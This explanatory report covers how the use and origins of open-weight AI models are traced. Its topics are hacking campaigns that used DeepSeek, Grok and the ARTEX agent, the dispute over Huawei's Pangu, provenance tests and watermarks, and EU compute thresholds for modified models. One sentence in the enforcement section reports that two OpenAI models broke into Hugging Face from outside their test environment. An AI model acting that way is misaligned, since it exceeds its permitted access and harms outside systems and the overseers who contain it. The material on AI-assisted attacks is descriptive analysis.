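|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | The firms and the Korean authorities | Anthropic |
| Main evidence | Leaked data, then files on two exposed servers | Accounts and activity on Anthropic's own service |
| When investigators knew the model | By 7 October, a week after the attacks came to light | From the start |
| When the public knew the model | 7 October | November, about two months after Anthropic noticed |
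| What they concluded about the attacker | Probably a Chinese speaker seeking money; nobody identified | A group backed by the Chinese government |
| What happened to the accounts | No closures reported | Anthropic closed them |

Anthropic knew more and could act sooner, but the public had to wait for the company to publish. In South Korea, the victims reported the leaks themselves, and the public learned which models were involved when CrowdStrike released its findings.

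Providers can also combine their records with outside evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts the company banned because their Korean-speaking operators were trying to develop malware. Some of this activity matched a report by the security company Trellix about attacks on foreign diplomatic missions in South Korea. OpenAI's records added the requests people made while preparing similar malware to Trellix's evidence from the attacks.

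Companies choose which of these cases to publish, so their reports can't show how much misuse the companies miss. CrowdStrike has found some misuse that continued for months. Between May and August 2026, four hacking groups ran attacks mostly with versions of Claude but also with DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to a WIRED story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The groups compromised health care organisations in Argentina and government targets in Brazil and Colombia. CrowdStrike could see which models they used because all four groups, like the attacker in South Korea, had left their servers open.

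### Local models on a North Korean server

A clearer case of private use became known two months before the Korean bank attacks. Genians, a South Korean security company, spent months examining a server used by Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korea's intelligence service. The group used the server for development and to control malicious software. The server's logs contained traces of three programs for running models locally, including Ollama, the program the internet scans searched for.

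The traces show that Ollama had been started as well as downloaded, because both of the key files it creates on first launch were present. Another of the programs had created a database for answering questions from a user's own documents, which suggests that the group had at least tried to connect a model to its own files. A developer or reseller could not have cut off access to models run this way by closing an account.

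Genians found no fine-tuned models or large sets of training data. It found many saved web pages in Korean on how to use AI, and judged that the group was still learning. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) was more definite, reporting that the group was "using local AI systems to target cryptocurrency and financial firms". Genians also found documents in Kimsuky's attacks that generative AI had apparently written, judging by features such as their layout, which resembled the templates of AI document services. That evidence doesn't connect the documents to the models on the server, and the group had also collected software for using OpenAI's hosted models.

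### PromptLock, a prototype mistaken for a threat

Software can refer to an open model even if no one has used it in an attack. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to release them. PromptLock contained instructions for a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, running in Ollama. It looked like private criminal use that no provider would notice.

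Researchers at New York University then recognised the software as their own. They had built it as a prototype for a study of how such an attack might work, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files, while testing it. ESET had seen no attacks with PromptLock and had said from the start that the sample might be only a proof of concept. Anyone who relied on the more memorable description, "first AI-powered ransomware", would have counted a university experiment as a crime.

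A malware sample shows that someone wrote a program, but investigators also need a victim, or records from a machine involved in an attack, to show that criminals used it. CrowdStrike had both in South Korea. The targets in the attacker's files overlapped with the firms named in earlier news reports, which is why BleepingComputer described the link as high-confidence. Genians had records from a machine that Kimsuky used in attacks, but no victim it could connect to the local models. For PromptLock, there was no known victim and there were no records from a machine involved in an attack.

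### Whether the open model made a difference

DeepSeek's open weights may have added little to the attacks on South Korean firms. The attacker also used Grok 4.6 and perhaps Claude, and the four groups that CrowdStrike studied earlier relied largely on Claude, so a capable hosted model might have done the same work. In Moon's *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that AI had supplied all the skills the attacker lacked, but that poor security had allowed the attacks to succeed. The regulator's inspections support his point about security, since they found deficiencies, including missing security updates, at 130 of 555 financial firms. Fixing these would help against attackers whichever model they used.

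The attacker made DeepSeek the main model in ARTEX, though Grok was also available. Price, fewer refusals or convenience could explain the choice, but the published evidence doesn't show the reason or how far the attacker would have got with Grok alone.

SpaceXAI could close the attacker's Grok account, and the reseller could stop supplying DeepSeek. As far as anyone has shown, the attacker was using DeepSeek through an account that a company could have closed. Because DeepSeek is an open model, the attacker could then have found another company that hosts it, or rented a server and run a copy. But closing accounts is less effective for any model if people can return through another reseller.

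The ARTEX case shows that withdrawing a tool can achieve little once people have copies. On 8 October its developer announced that the project would become closed source because of the misuse, as The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports. The GitHub page came down, but modified versions in English and Korean remained available. Nine days later CrowdStrike saw another ARTEX installation begin attacking organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes this campaign to a group linked to China, which used DeepSeek and another commercial model. This group's server had also exposed its files intermittently, as Bot Mutiny reported in November, and CrowdStrike recovered records of the agents' work from it.

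## Huawei's Pangu model and tests of whether one model derives from another

On 4 July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had published Pangu's weights four days earlier and presented the model as its own work. HonestAGI's main evidence was a statistical pattern in the weights. It had no leaked name like the one that revealed the base model of Cursor's Composer 2.

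### What HonestAGI measured

Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters on any one piece of text. Pangu has 72 billion parameters, about five times as many as Qwen2.5-14B. HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made Pangu by upcycling, which means starting a larger model from the weights of a smaller one and training it further. Alibaba had openly used this method to turn a small Qwen model into Qwen1.5-MoE.

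HonestAGI set out its case in Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). The paper lists six authors, but Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* that it could not contact the group or find out who was behind it.

Each layer of a language model contains four grids of numbers that control attention, the mechanism by which the model relates words to one another. HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each grid, which measures how widely they are spread. Doing this for every layer gave a curve from the model's first layer to its last. The group rescaled the curves so that only their shapes mattered, then calculated the correlation between the curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means that two curves rise and fall together exactly, while unrelated curves should score much lower.

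For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also matched closely for several models whose origins were already public, including a version of Llama that Nvidia fine-tuned and the upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE.

HonestAGI's page on GitHub soon disappeared, but a copy survives in *LLM-Fingerprint*, posted by sweetsky123. It adds a comparison of attention biases, a set of extra numbers that Qwen models used up to version 2.5 and most other open models had dropped. Pangu had them too, and their curves resembled Qwen's. The group concedes that one or two such overlaps could be coincidence but argues that Pangu has too many for that. It also mentions messages from people who claimed to work on Huawei's team, but says it could not verify them.

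### Huawei's denial and the technical objections

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab acknowledged using open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

The reply about code addressed a separate piece of evidence, the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", which HonestAGI had found in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's*). The line suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code for running a model. It is weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights, because a company can use someone else's code to run weights it trained itself, and open-source licences normally require it to keep the copyright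 notice.

Building on Qwen's weights would probably have been lawful, since Alibaba releases most Qwen models under a permissive licence. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* explains that Huawei wanted to show that models trained on its own Ascend chips could compete with the world's best. The accusation was serious because a model that had inherited its abilities from Qwen would be much weaker evidence for the chips.

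Some commentators on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations are too crude to establish that one model came from another. The objection has merit, because the measure reduces each grid of millions of numbers to a single number, and two curves that both rise steadily across layers will correlate strongly whether or not the models are related. Correlations within the Qwen family went as high as 0.9, not far below Pangu's 0.927. If shared design and training methods explain some of those scores, a company that closely followed Alibaba's published methods might also score high without copying any weights.

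*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) later reported that HonestAGI's method classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for methods that identify related models. The method is therefore much better than its critics assumed. But LeaFBench has no models enlarged from smaller ones, which is how Huawei allegedly made Pangu, and HonestAGI itself checked only one known upcycled model.

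The two sides did not agree on a verdict at the time. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a further comparison of 25 models, and the February 2026 version of their paper still lists it as "of unclear origin". Huawei had published the weights, and the calculation needs little more than a standard function, so *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) slightly overstates the problem when it says that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. But the two sides lacked a test with a known error rate that both had accepted beforehand.

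### Tests that compare weights

A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another. Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them directly. Researchers often call the patterns they look for "fingerprints", which, unlike a file's digital fingerprint, can survive fine-tuning.

A similarity score means little until investigators know what unrelated models score. *FNF* (2026) reports that one common measure, CKA, gives high scores even to clearly unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir draw the same lesson from Pangu, where people argued for days over a score of 0.927 until someone showed it beside the scores of unrelated pairs.

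Zhang and Goldstein calculate a probability instead of choosing an arbitrary cut-off. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and their method finds the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. Further training changes the numbers but tends not to change their overall orientation, so the best rotation is close to zero for related models and random for unrelated ones. In case someone has reordered the numbers, the method also searches every possible order for the best match.

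If each list has *n* numbers, the match gets a score, *c*, that reaches *n* when it is perfect. The probability that two unrelated models would score at least *c* is at most about

*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

where *n*! is the number of possible orders. Multiplying by *n*! corrects for having searched them all.

An experiment in the paper shows how much this correction can matter. The researchers replaced the vocabulary of a small Qwen model, for which *n* is 896, and retrained it. Pangu's vocabulary also differs from Qwen's. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, *c* was 94.5, which gives a probability of about 1 in 10^1939 without the correction. But there are about 10^2258 ways to order 896 numbers, so finding a match that good among them is not evidence of derivation. By 3.3 billion tokens, *c* had risen to 179.6 and the corrected probability was about 1 in 10^4750. The model was derived from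 Qwen throughout, so the corrected test failed to detect this at the first check.

Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool, modelDNA, for speed. It reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model whose full file is about 15 gigabytes, and compares it with stored samples from 37 base models. A scan takes about two minutes on a laptop. The tool combines HonestAGI's curves with three other kinds of comparison, and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. The strongest verdict it gives is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. The developers made it cautious because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative.

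The tool can also analyse some merged models. People usually merge models by averaging their weights in chosen proportions, and the same proportions then hold in any sample of the weights. For a model whose maker had published the proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It needed a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list can produce misleading proportions. Although the estimates were close, the tool did not certify that the model was a merge, because two of the parents were so similar.

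*AWM* (Zeng, 2026) compares models' weight matrices after correcting for changes that could hide a relationship, and the method takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Casper and colleagues also describe Zhu and colleagues' tests of whether two models were trained independently. One version of these tests can make some comparisons between models with different structures.

### Tests that only ask questions

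A company that offers a model through a website or an app can keep its weights private, so outsiders can compare only its answers. Sometimes an unusual piece of knowledge is enough to identify a copy. In June 2024 people showed that a project called Llama3-V was largely a copy of a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. One test checked whether Llama3-V could give the modern characters for rare inscriptions on oracle bones, the earliest known Chinese writing. Such a test works only if investigators know of something peculiar in the original's training data.

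Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs no such knowledge. The investigator sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and the possible base model, and records only the next token each produces. The test leaves out prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost every model would continue them the same way. The score is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

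The investigator also needs several control models, which resemble the base in purpose and ability but have no known connection to the suspect. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it agrees with the base significantly more often than with any control. This comparison replaces a fixed threshold, which would be hard to set because light fine-tuning leaves far more agreement than heavy fine-tuning.

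### How often the tests go wrong

| Test | What it needs | What the researchers tried it on | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Goldstein | Both models' weights | LeaFBench, plus 25 other models | None on LeaFBench |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Part of the suspect's weights | 13 derivatives and 107 unrelated pairs | None |
| Zeng | Both models' weights | 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs | None |
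| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the base and the controls | More than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters | 5–10% of matches wrong; 10–20% of derivatives missed |

The perfect scores come from fairly small trials. If a test makes no mistakes on 107 unrelated pairs, its true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. At that rate, comparing one suspect with modelDNA's 37 base models would produce about one false match per scan. The real rate is probably much lower, because even the highest-scoring unrelated pair was well below the tool's threshold, but 107 pairs are too few to show how low. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result as "no errors at this scale". They also left two difficult cases out of the score. In one of them, the tool reported no match for a model that its maker had deepened from 32 layers to 48.

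Nikolić and colleagues report worse figures, but they tested many more models and did so without using the models' weights. Between one in twenty and one in ten of their matches were wrong, so a company facing legal action over a single match would have good reason to object. That proportion would be higher in a collection with fewer real derivatives, because the test would produce fewer true matches for each false one. The results also don't show how well the test works on the largest open models, which have hundreds of times as many parameters as any model tested.

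Extensive further training is a problem for both kinds of test. Nikolić and colleagues expect theirs to miss derivatives whose behaviour has changed too much. *SeedPrints* finds that existing fingerprint methods become unreliable in large-scale pretraining, because the patterns they rely on appear only after substantial training. Zhang and Goldstein nevertheless report strong results for models trained on trillions of extra tokens. Most of these trials involved people who had no reason to hide a model's origin. Researchers have shown that deliberate disguise can defeat some fingerprints previously thought robust, so a negative result does not show that a model is original if its developer had a motive to hide the base model.

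### A worked example

Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 prompts to a base model and a suspect model, and the two produce the same next word on 620 of them. Unrelated models agree with this base model 50% of the time. If the suspect model were unrelated, its score would still vary from one set of prompts to another. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The suspect model's 62% is 12 points above the baseline, or about 7.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 60 trillion attempts.

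This result falls short of proof because the calculation assumes that every unrelated model agrees with the base on 50% of the prompts. Suppose one of the controls is not a derivative but was trained on many of the same web pages and books as the base. It therefore responds similarly and agrees with the base on 58% of the prompts, only 4 points below the suspect. Because both scores come from samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The suspect's lead is then only 1.8 standard errors, compared with the 7.6 an investigator would have reported without that control.

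More prompts would not solve this problem. With 10,000 prompts, the same 4-point lead would be nearly six standard errors, which would show convincingly that the suspect resembles the base more than the control does, but not why. The suspect's developer might have used even more of the same training data, or trained the model on the base's answers. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that shared data could cause false matches and advise choosing controls carefully. But companies rarely publish their training data, so an investigator may not know which models would make good controls.

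Comparing weights largely avoids this difficulty. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, one for each combination of two random starting points and two datasets. Models matched when they shared a starting point and not otherwise, whatever data they were trained on. For the same reason, weight tests cannot detect distillation, because a model trained from scratch on Qwen's answers would share none of Qwen's weights, although it might answer very much like Qwen.

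The threshold also has to rise when an investigator doesn't know which base model to suspect and tests every candidate. Suppose there are 2,000 candidates, none of them the real base. Agreement between unrelated models averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points across pairs, or about 5.2 points including sampling error. A score of 62% is therefore only 2.3 standard deviations above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 1% of the candidates will score at least that high, and the search will wrongly identify around 20 models as the base.

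To keep the risk of even one false match down to 1%, the investigator must divide that 1% among 2,000 comparisons. To count as a match, a candidate then has to score about 4.4 standard deviations above average, which means agreeing with the suspect on 73% of the prompts. The test would miss a real base that scored 62%. Confirming a suspicion about one named base is therefore much easier than searching for an unknown one. HonestAGI's case would be stronger if the group had suspected Qwen2.5-14B before running any comparisons, but it does not explain in its paper how it chose that model.

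### Marks that a developer adds before release

A developer can put an identifying mark in a model before publishing it, rather than rely on patterns that training happens to leave. For some marks, the developer secretly trains the model to give an odd reply to an unlikely prompt, then later tries that prompt on a suspect model. The developer can also add a faint pattern to the weights, which someone with a copy of the weights can look for.

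A text watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. If half the words in ordinary text would be favoured by chance, a 1,000-word document with 620 favoured words is 7.6 standard errors above expectation. The same proportion in a 200-word letter would be only 3.4 standard errors above, so short texts are harder to attribute.

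Many text watermarks depend on the software that picks each word, which the user of a downloaded model can replace. Watermarks built into the weights avoid this problem but may not survive changes to the model. Casper and colleagues review evaluations which found that fine-tuning, merging and compression can each make current watermarks for tracing text undetectable. Some other methods have resisted removal fairly well, though distillation can still defeat them. No standard benchmark covers the combinations of changes that real users make, such as fine-tuning a model and then compressing it.

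Yoon and colleagues go further and call text watermarks "fundamentally brittle", arguing that even brief training on a small dataset can erase one. They were promoting an alternative, and they cite other people's work for this point rather than testing it themselves. But the evidence suggests that the patterns training leaves behind last longer than many added marks. In the trial by Bin Adil and Aamir, these patterns survived fine-tuning and long further training. An added mark has one advantage, which is that if the developer keeps the secret question private, an odd reply from a suspect model is hard to explain by shared training data. Text watermarks are less conclusive, since people have shown that they can imitate another provider's watermark.

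A developer accused of copying might prefer to prove how it trained its model. Researchers have designed cryptographic records that would let a company such as Huawei show that it followed a particular training process without revealing its data. Casper and colleagues report that producing such proofs is still far too expensive for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data.

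### Models that outsiders cannot test

Each of these tests needs the suspect model's weights, its answers to chosen questions, or text it has written. HonestAGI could test Pangu only because Huawei had published it. Had Huawei offered the model only as a service, investigators would have had to rely on the model's answers, and if the company had used it only internally, they would have had nothing to compare. Provenance tests therefore put most of the scrutiny on developers who publish their models, which could give a company that had copied another model a reason not to release its own.

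Even a product that the public can use may be hard to test. The test by Nikolić and colleagues works only if the investigator can send any prompt and see how the model continues it. A customer-service assistant may refuse anything that isn't about a booking, and the company's hidden instructions can change what it writes. The model that summarises Airbnb's support calls is even harder to test, because its summaries stay inside the company.

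The hospital that turns doctors' notes into letters for patients is only slightly more exposed. Its letters go to people outside the hospital, but each is short, a doctor may have edited it, and it carries a watermark only if the base model had one that survived the hospital's changes to the model. An investigator could not collect many letters without breaching patients' privacy.

A court or regulator that can demand a copy of the weights could learn much more about the model's origin. The hospital's technicians could run a tool like modelDNA on their own machines and hand over only the result. The test would identify a likely base model, but it would not show what data the hospital had used to fine-tune it or whether its safeguards still worked.

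## The EU rule for those who modify a model

In the European Union, a regulator can demand documents from the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model and test that provider's model. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says that, as a guide, a downstream modifier becomes a provider when its changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its doctors' notes is therefore very unlikely to be a provider, while a company that retrains a model as heavily as Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 probably is.

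The rules come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act recognises that people can fine-tune one model into another, but it does not specify how large the change has to be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an answer. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

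### When a modifier becomes a provider

In principle, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, its capabilities, or its "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. All three are difficult to measure, so the European Commission uses compute as a stand-in.

The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because fine-tuning on the same documents takes about ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would therefore cover some changes to a large model but exempt the same changes to a small one.

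A modifier may not know how much compute the original took. Many developers who release weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from writing technical documentation, so they may never have published the figure. The modifier should then estimate it. If it can't, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk
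- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model

Each figure is a third of a compute threshold used elsewhere in the rules. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, with some exceptions, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

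### The sum for Kimi K2.5

A common approximation for language models is

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of data. Making the prediction takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes the other four.

Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters on any one token. The European Commission gives the formula with total parameters, because it has in mind "dense" models, which use all their parameters every time. For Kimi the active number is the right one. The guidelines also describe a more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and idle parameters add almost nothing to that count. As for the tokens, Moonshot has reported training the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion and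 then using about 15 trillion more, of text and images, to make K2.5. With 30 trillion as a round figure:

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of that is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The true threshold is probably a little higher, since the sum leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning, but the Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 on 100 million tokens, or roughly 150,000 notes of 500 words each. That takes about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The hospital could simply compare token counts, because the number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out. The original model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so a modifier reaches the threshold at about 10 trillion.

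If an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2, the hospital spends $22 on computing and the new provider at least $2.2 million. These figures follow one of the European Commission's worked examples, which assumes that an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed on average. At that rate, the hospital's fine-tuning would take 11 hours on one chip, although in practice it would need several chips at once to hold so large a model. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.1 million chip-hours.

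Two details of the calculation can change the legal result. The first is the parameter count. Kimi's active parameters put the model at a little over half the systemic-risk line, but using its total parameters by mistake would give 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, far above that line. Second, a firm that could not estimate Kimi's compute would face the lower fixed threshold, which it would reach at about 170 billion tokens instead of 10 trillion. The hospital would still be far below that threshold, but a company planning a large training run has good reason to calculate the compute correctly.

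### What Composer 2 would owe

Cursor's figures imply that it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model, or about nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, it used about 17 times the threshold. Neither multiple depends on the estimate for Kimi.

Some of Cursor's compute might not count toward the threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, and reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate practice attempts. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if almost nine-tenths of Cursor's compute were excluded.

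Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, and Cursor's co-founder said Composer 2 could not write poems. This looks like the weaker argument, because the Commission counts code as text, and a model that can plan software, edit files and run commands is much less narrow than a chess program.

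If Cursor is a provider and offers the model in the EU, it has four main duties, wherever it is based. It must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body), give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A modifier has to meet these duties only for its own changes. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

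Publishing a summary is the duty most likely to reveal where a model came from. The Commission's template has a field for any general-purpose models the new model was made from, so a summary for Composer 2 should have named Kimi K2.5. If Cursor was a provider, this duty already applied when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

Cursor may also have taken on duties that Moonshot did not have. When a company builds on existing weights, the European Commission counts the compute used to train those weights toward the new model's total. If Kimi's 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP was a quarter of the total for Composer 2, that total was about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold for systemic risk. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and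 report serious incidents. The total is based on a rounded fraction from Cursor and an outside estimate of Kimi's compute, but it would have to be more than double the true figure for Composer 2 to fall below the threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could do little about this until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to request information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove existing copies.

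On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Providers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. The office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the office's enforcement powers took effect.

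*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels that the AI Office has opened for reporting problems. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach within the office's remit. Companies that build on a model can report a provider that has not met its duties to them, and people who work with a provider can report it in confidence. The third channel could help with private use, since people who work with a company may be the only ones who know how much it has retrained a model. But the office can miss even a serious incident at a prominent company. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from outside their test environment, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

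### Internal, research and personal use

Most private modifications use far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, so their makers never need an exception. The Act's exceptions matter to an organisation that retrains a model heavily and keeps it for its own use.

The duties on models begin when a provider places one "on the market". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, excludes a company's internal use of its own model only if the internal process is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. Under the 2025 guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for an internal process that is essential to a service or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

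So if a bank retrained Kimi past the threshold and used it only to tidy up minutes of staff meetings, it would have no duties as a provider. It would have those duties if it used the same model to decide which customers' accounts to freeze, even if no customer interacted with the model. Airbnb's summaries of support calls are harder to classify. Staff could do their work without them, but a guest's refund might depend on a detail that a summary left out. The hospital could not rely on the exception for internal use, because its letters are part of a service to patients. It has no provider duties only because its fine-tuning is so small.

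The bank would also lose its exception if it kept training. After it added about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to Kimi, a little over twice the threshold, the model's total training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP and the bank would have to notify the Commission. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The rules on models would reveal purely internal use only at this point, and few organisations would train a model that far just for their own staff.

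The Act has a broader exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A university that modifies an open model for a study can rely on this exemption however much compute it uses, but a company that later sells the result cannot.

Article 2(10), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, exempts individuals from duties when they use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home therefore has nothing to report. Uploading the result for free may not change that, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

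A company decides for itself whether its use is internal or its training stayed below the one-third threshold. It doesn't have to file a form to use any of these exceptions or send anyone the calculation.

### High-risk systems and their later deadlines

A separate set of duties applies to AI systems, the finished applications in which models run. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the two sets of duties come from different articles of the Act, and that it is often unclear where a model ends and a system begins. The Act classifies a system as high-risk because of what people use it for, such as hiring, credit decisions or policing, regardless of compute. The hospital's letter-writing tool probably isn't high-risk, but a system that used the same fine-tuned model to decide which emergency patients to treat first would be.

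Private use offers less protection from the Act's rules on systems than from its rules on models. The Act's definition of "putting into service", also on Mishcon de Reya's site, applies only to systems and includes supplying one for one's own use. A hospital that built an emergency system for its own wards would therefore be the system's provider, although it had used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that would make it a provider of the model. The hospital would have to register the system in an EU database, where the public could learn that it existed. Its technical documentation would have to describe any pre-trained components from other companies and how the hospital had changed them, so an inspector could learn which model the system used.

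These duties have not started yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* confirms that the duties on models and the AI Office's powers over their providers kept their original dates.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
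| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Models already on the market before August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

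One of the postponed rules could help developers learn more about who uses their models. The amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model for it. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, Alibaba would need an agreement with every European hospital or bank that put Qwen into a high-risk system, including those it didn't know about. That seems hard to achieve when anyone can download the weights.

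### California, China and the rescinded US export rule

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It is unclear whether the law covers a firm that adds a little training to another company's model that is already above the threshold. The law defines a developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, which suggests that it does not. Composer 2, at roughly 2.3 × 10^25, is below the threshold even with Moonshot's compute included.

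SB 53 requires developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The EU's rules would not routinely give the Commission such information about ordinary internal use. But SB 53's duty covers only a few very large developers, so it does not apply to a bank running a modified Qwen.

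China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and *Beyond the Binary* notes that they apply to both open and closed models. They expressly exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese bank can therefore fine-tune DeepSeek for its own staff without filing anything under the Measures. If it offered the same model to the public as a chatbot, it would probably need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator, however little training it had done. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed, and it has told public applications to display the name of the registered model they use. A similar rule would have required Cursor to name the model it used, which it did not do at launch.

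In the US, the Biden administration introduced export controls in January 2025 on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The controls did not cover published weights. They also exempted models made by further training a published one, if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or a tenth of the original's compute, whichever was higher. The hospital could have sent its model abroad without a licence. Cursor's own training, at about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, would have exceeded that allowance, but Composer 2's total training compute was too low for the controls to apply. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the controls and would not enforce them.

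| | What brings a modified model under the rule | Purely internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU, duties on models | Changes that take more than a third of the original's compute, as a guide | Mostly outside, unless the model poses systemic risk or people's rights are affected |
| California | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | The largest developers report risk assessments to the state |
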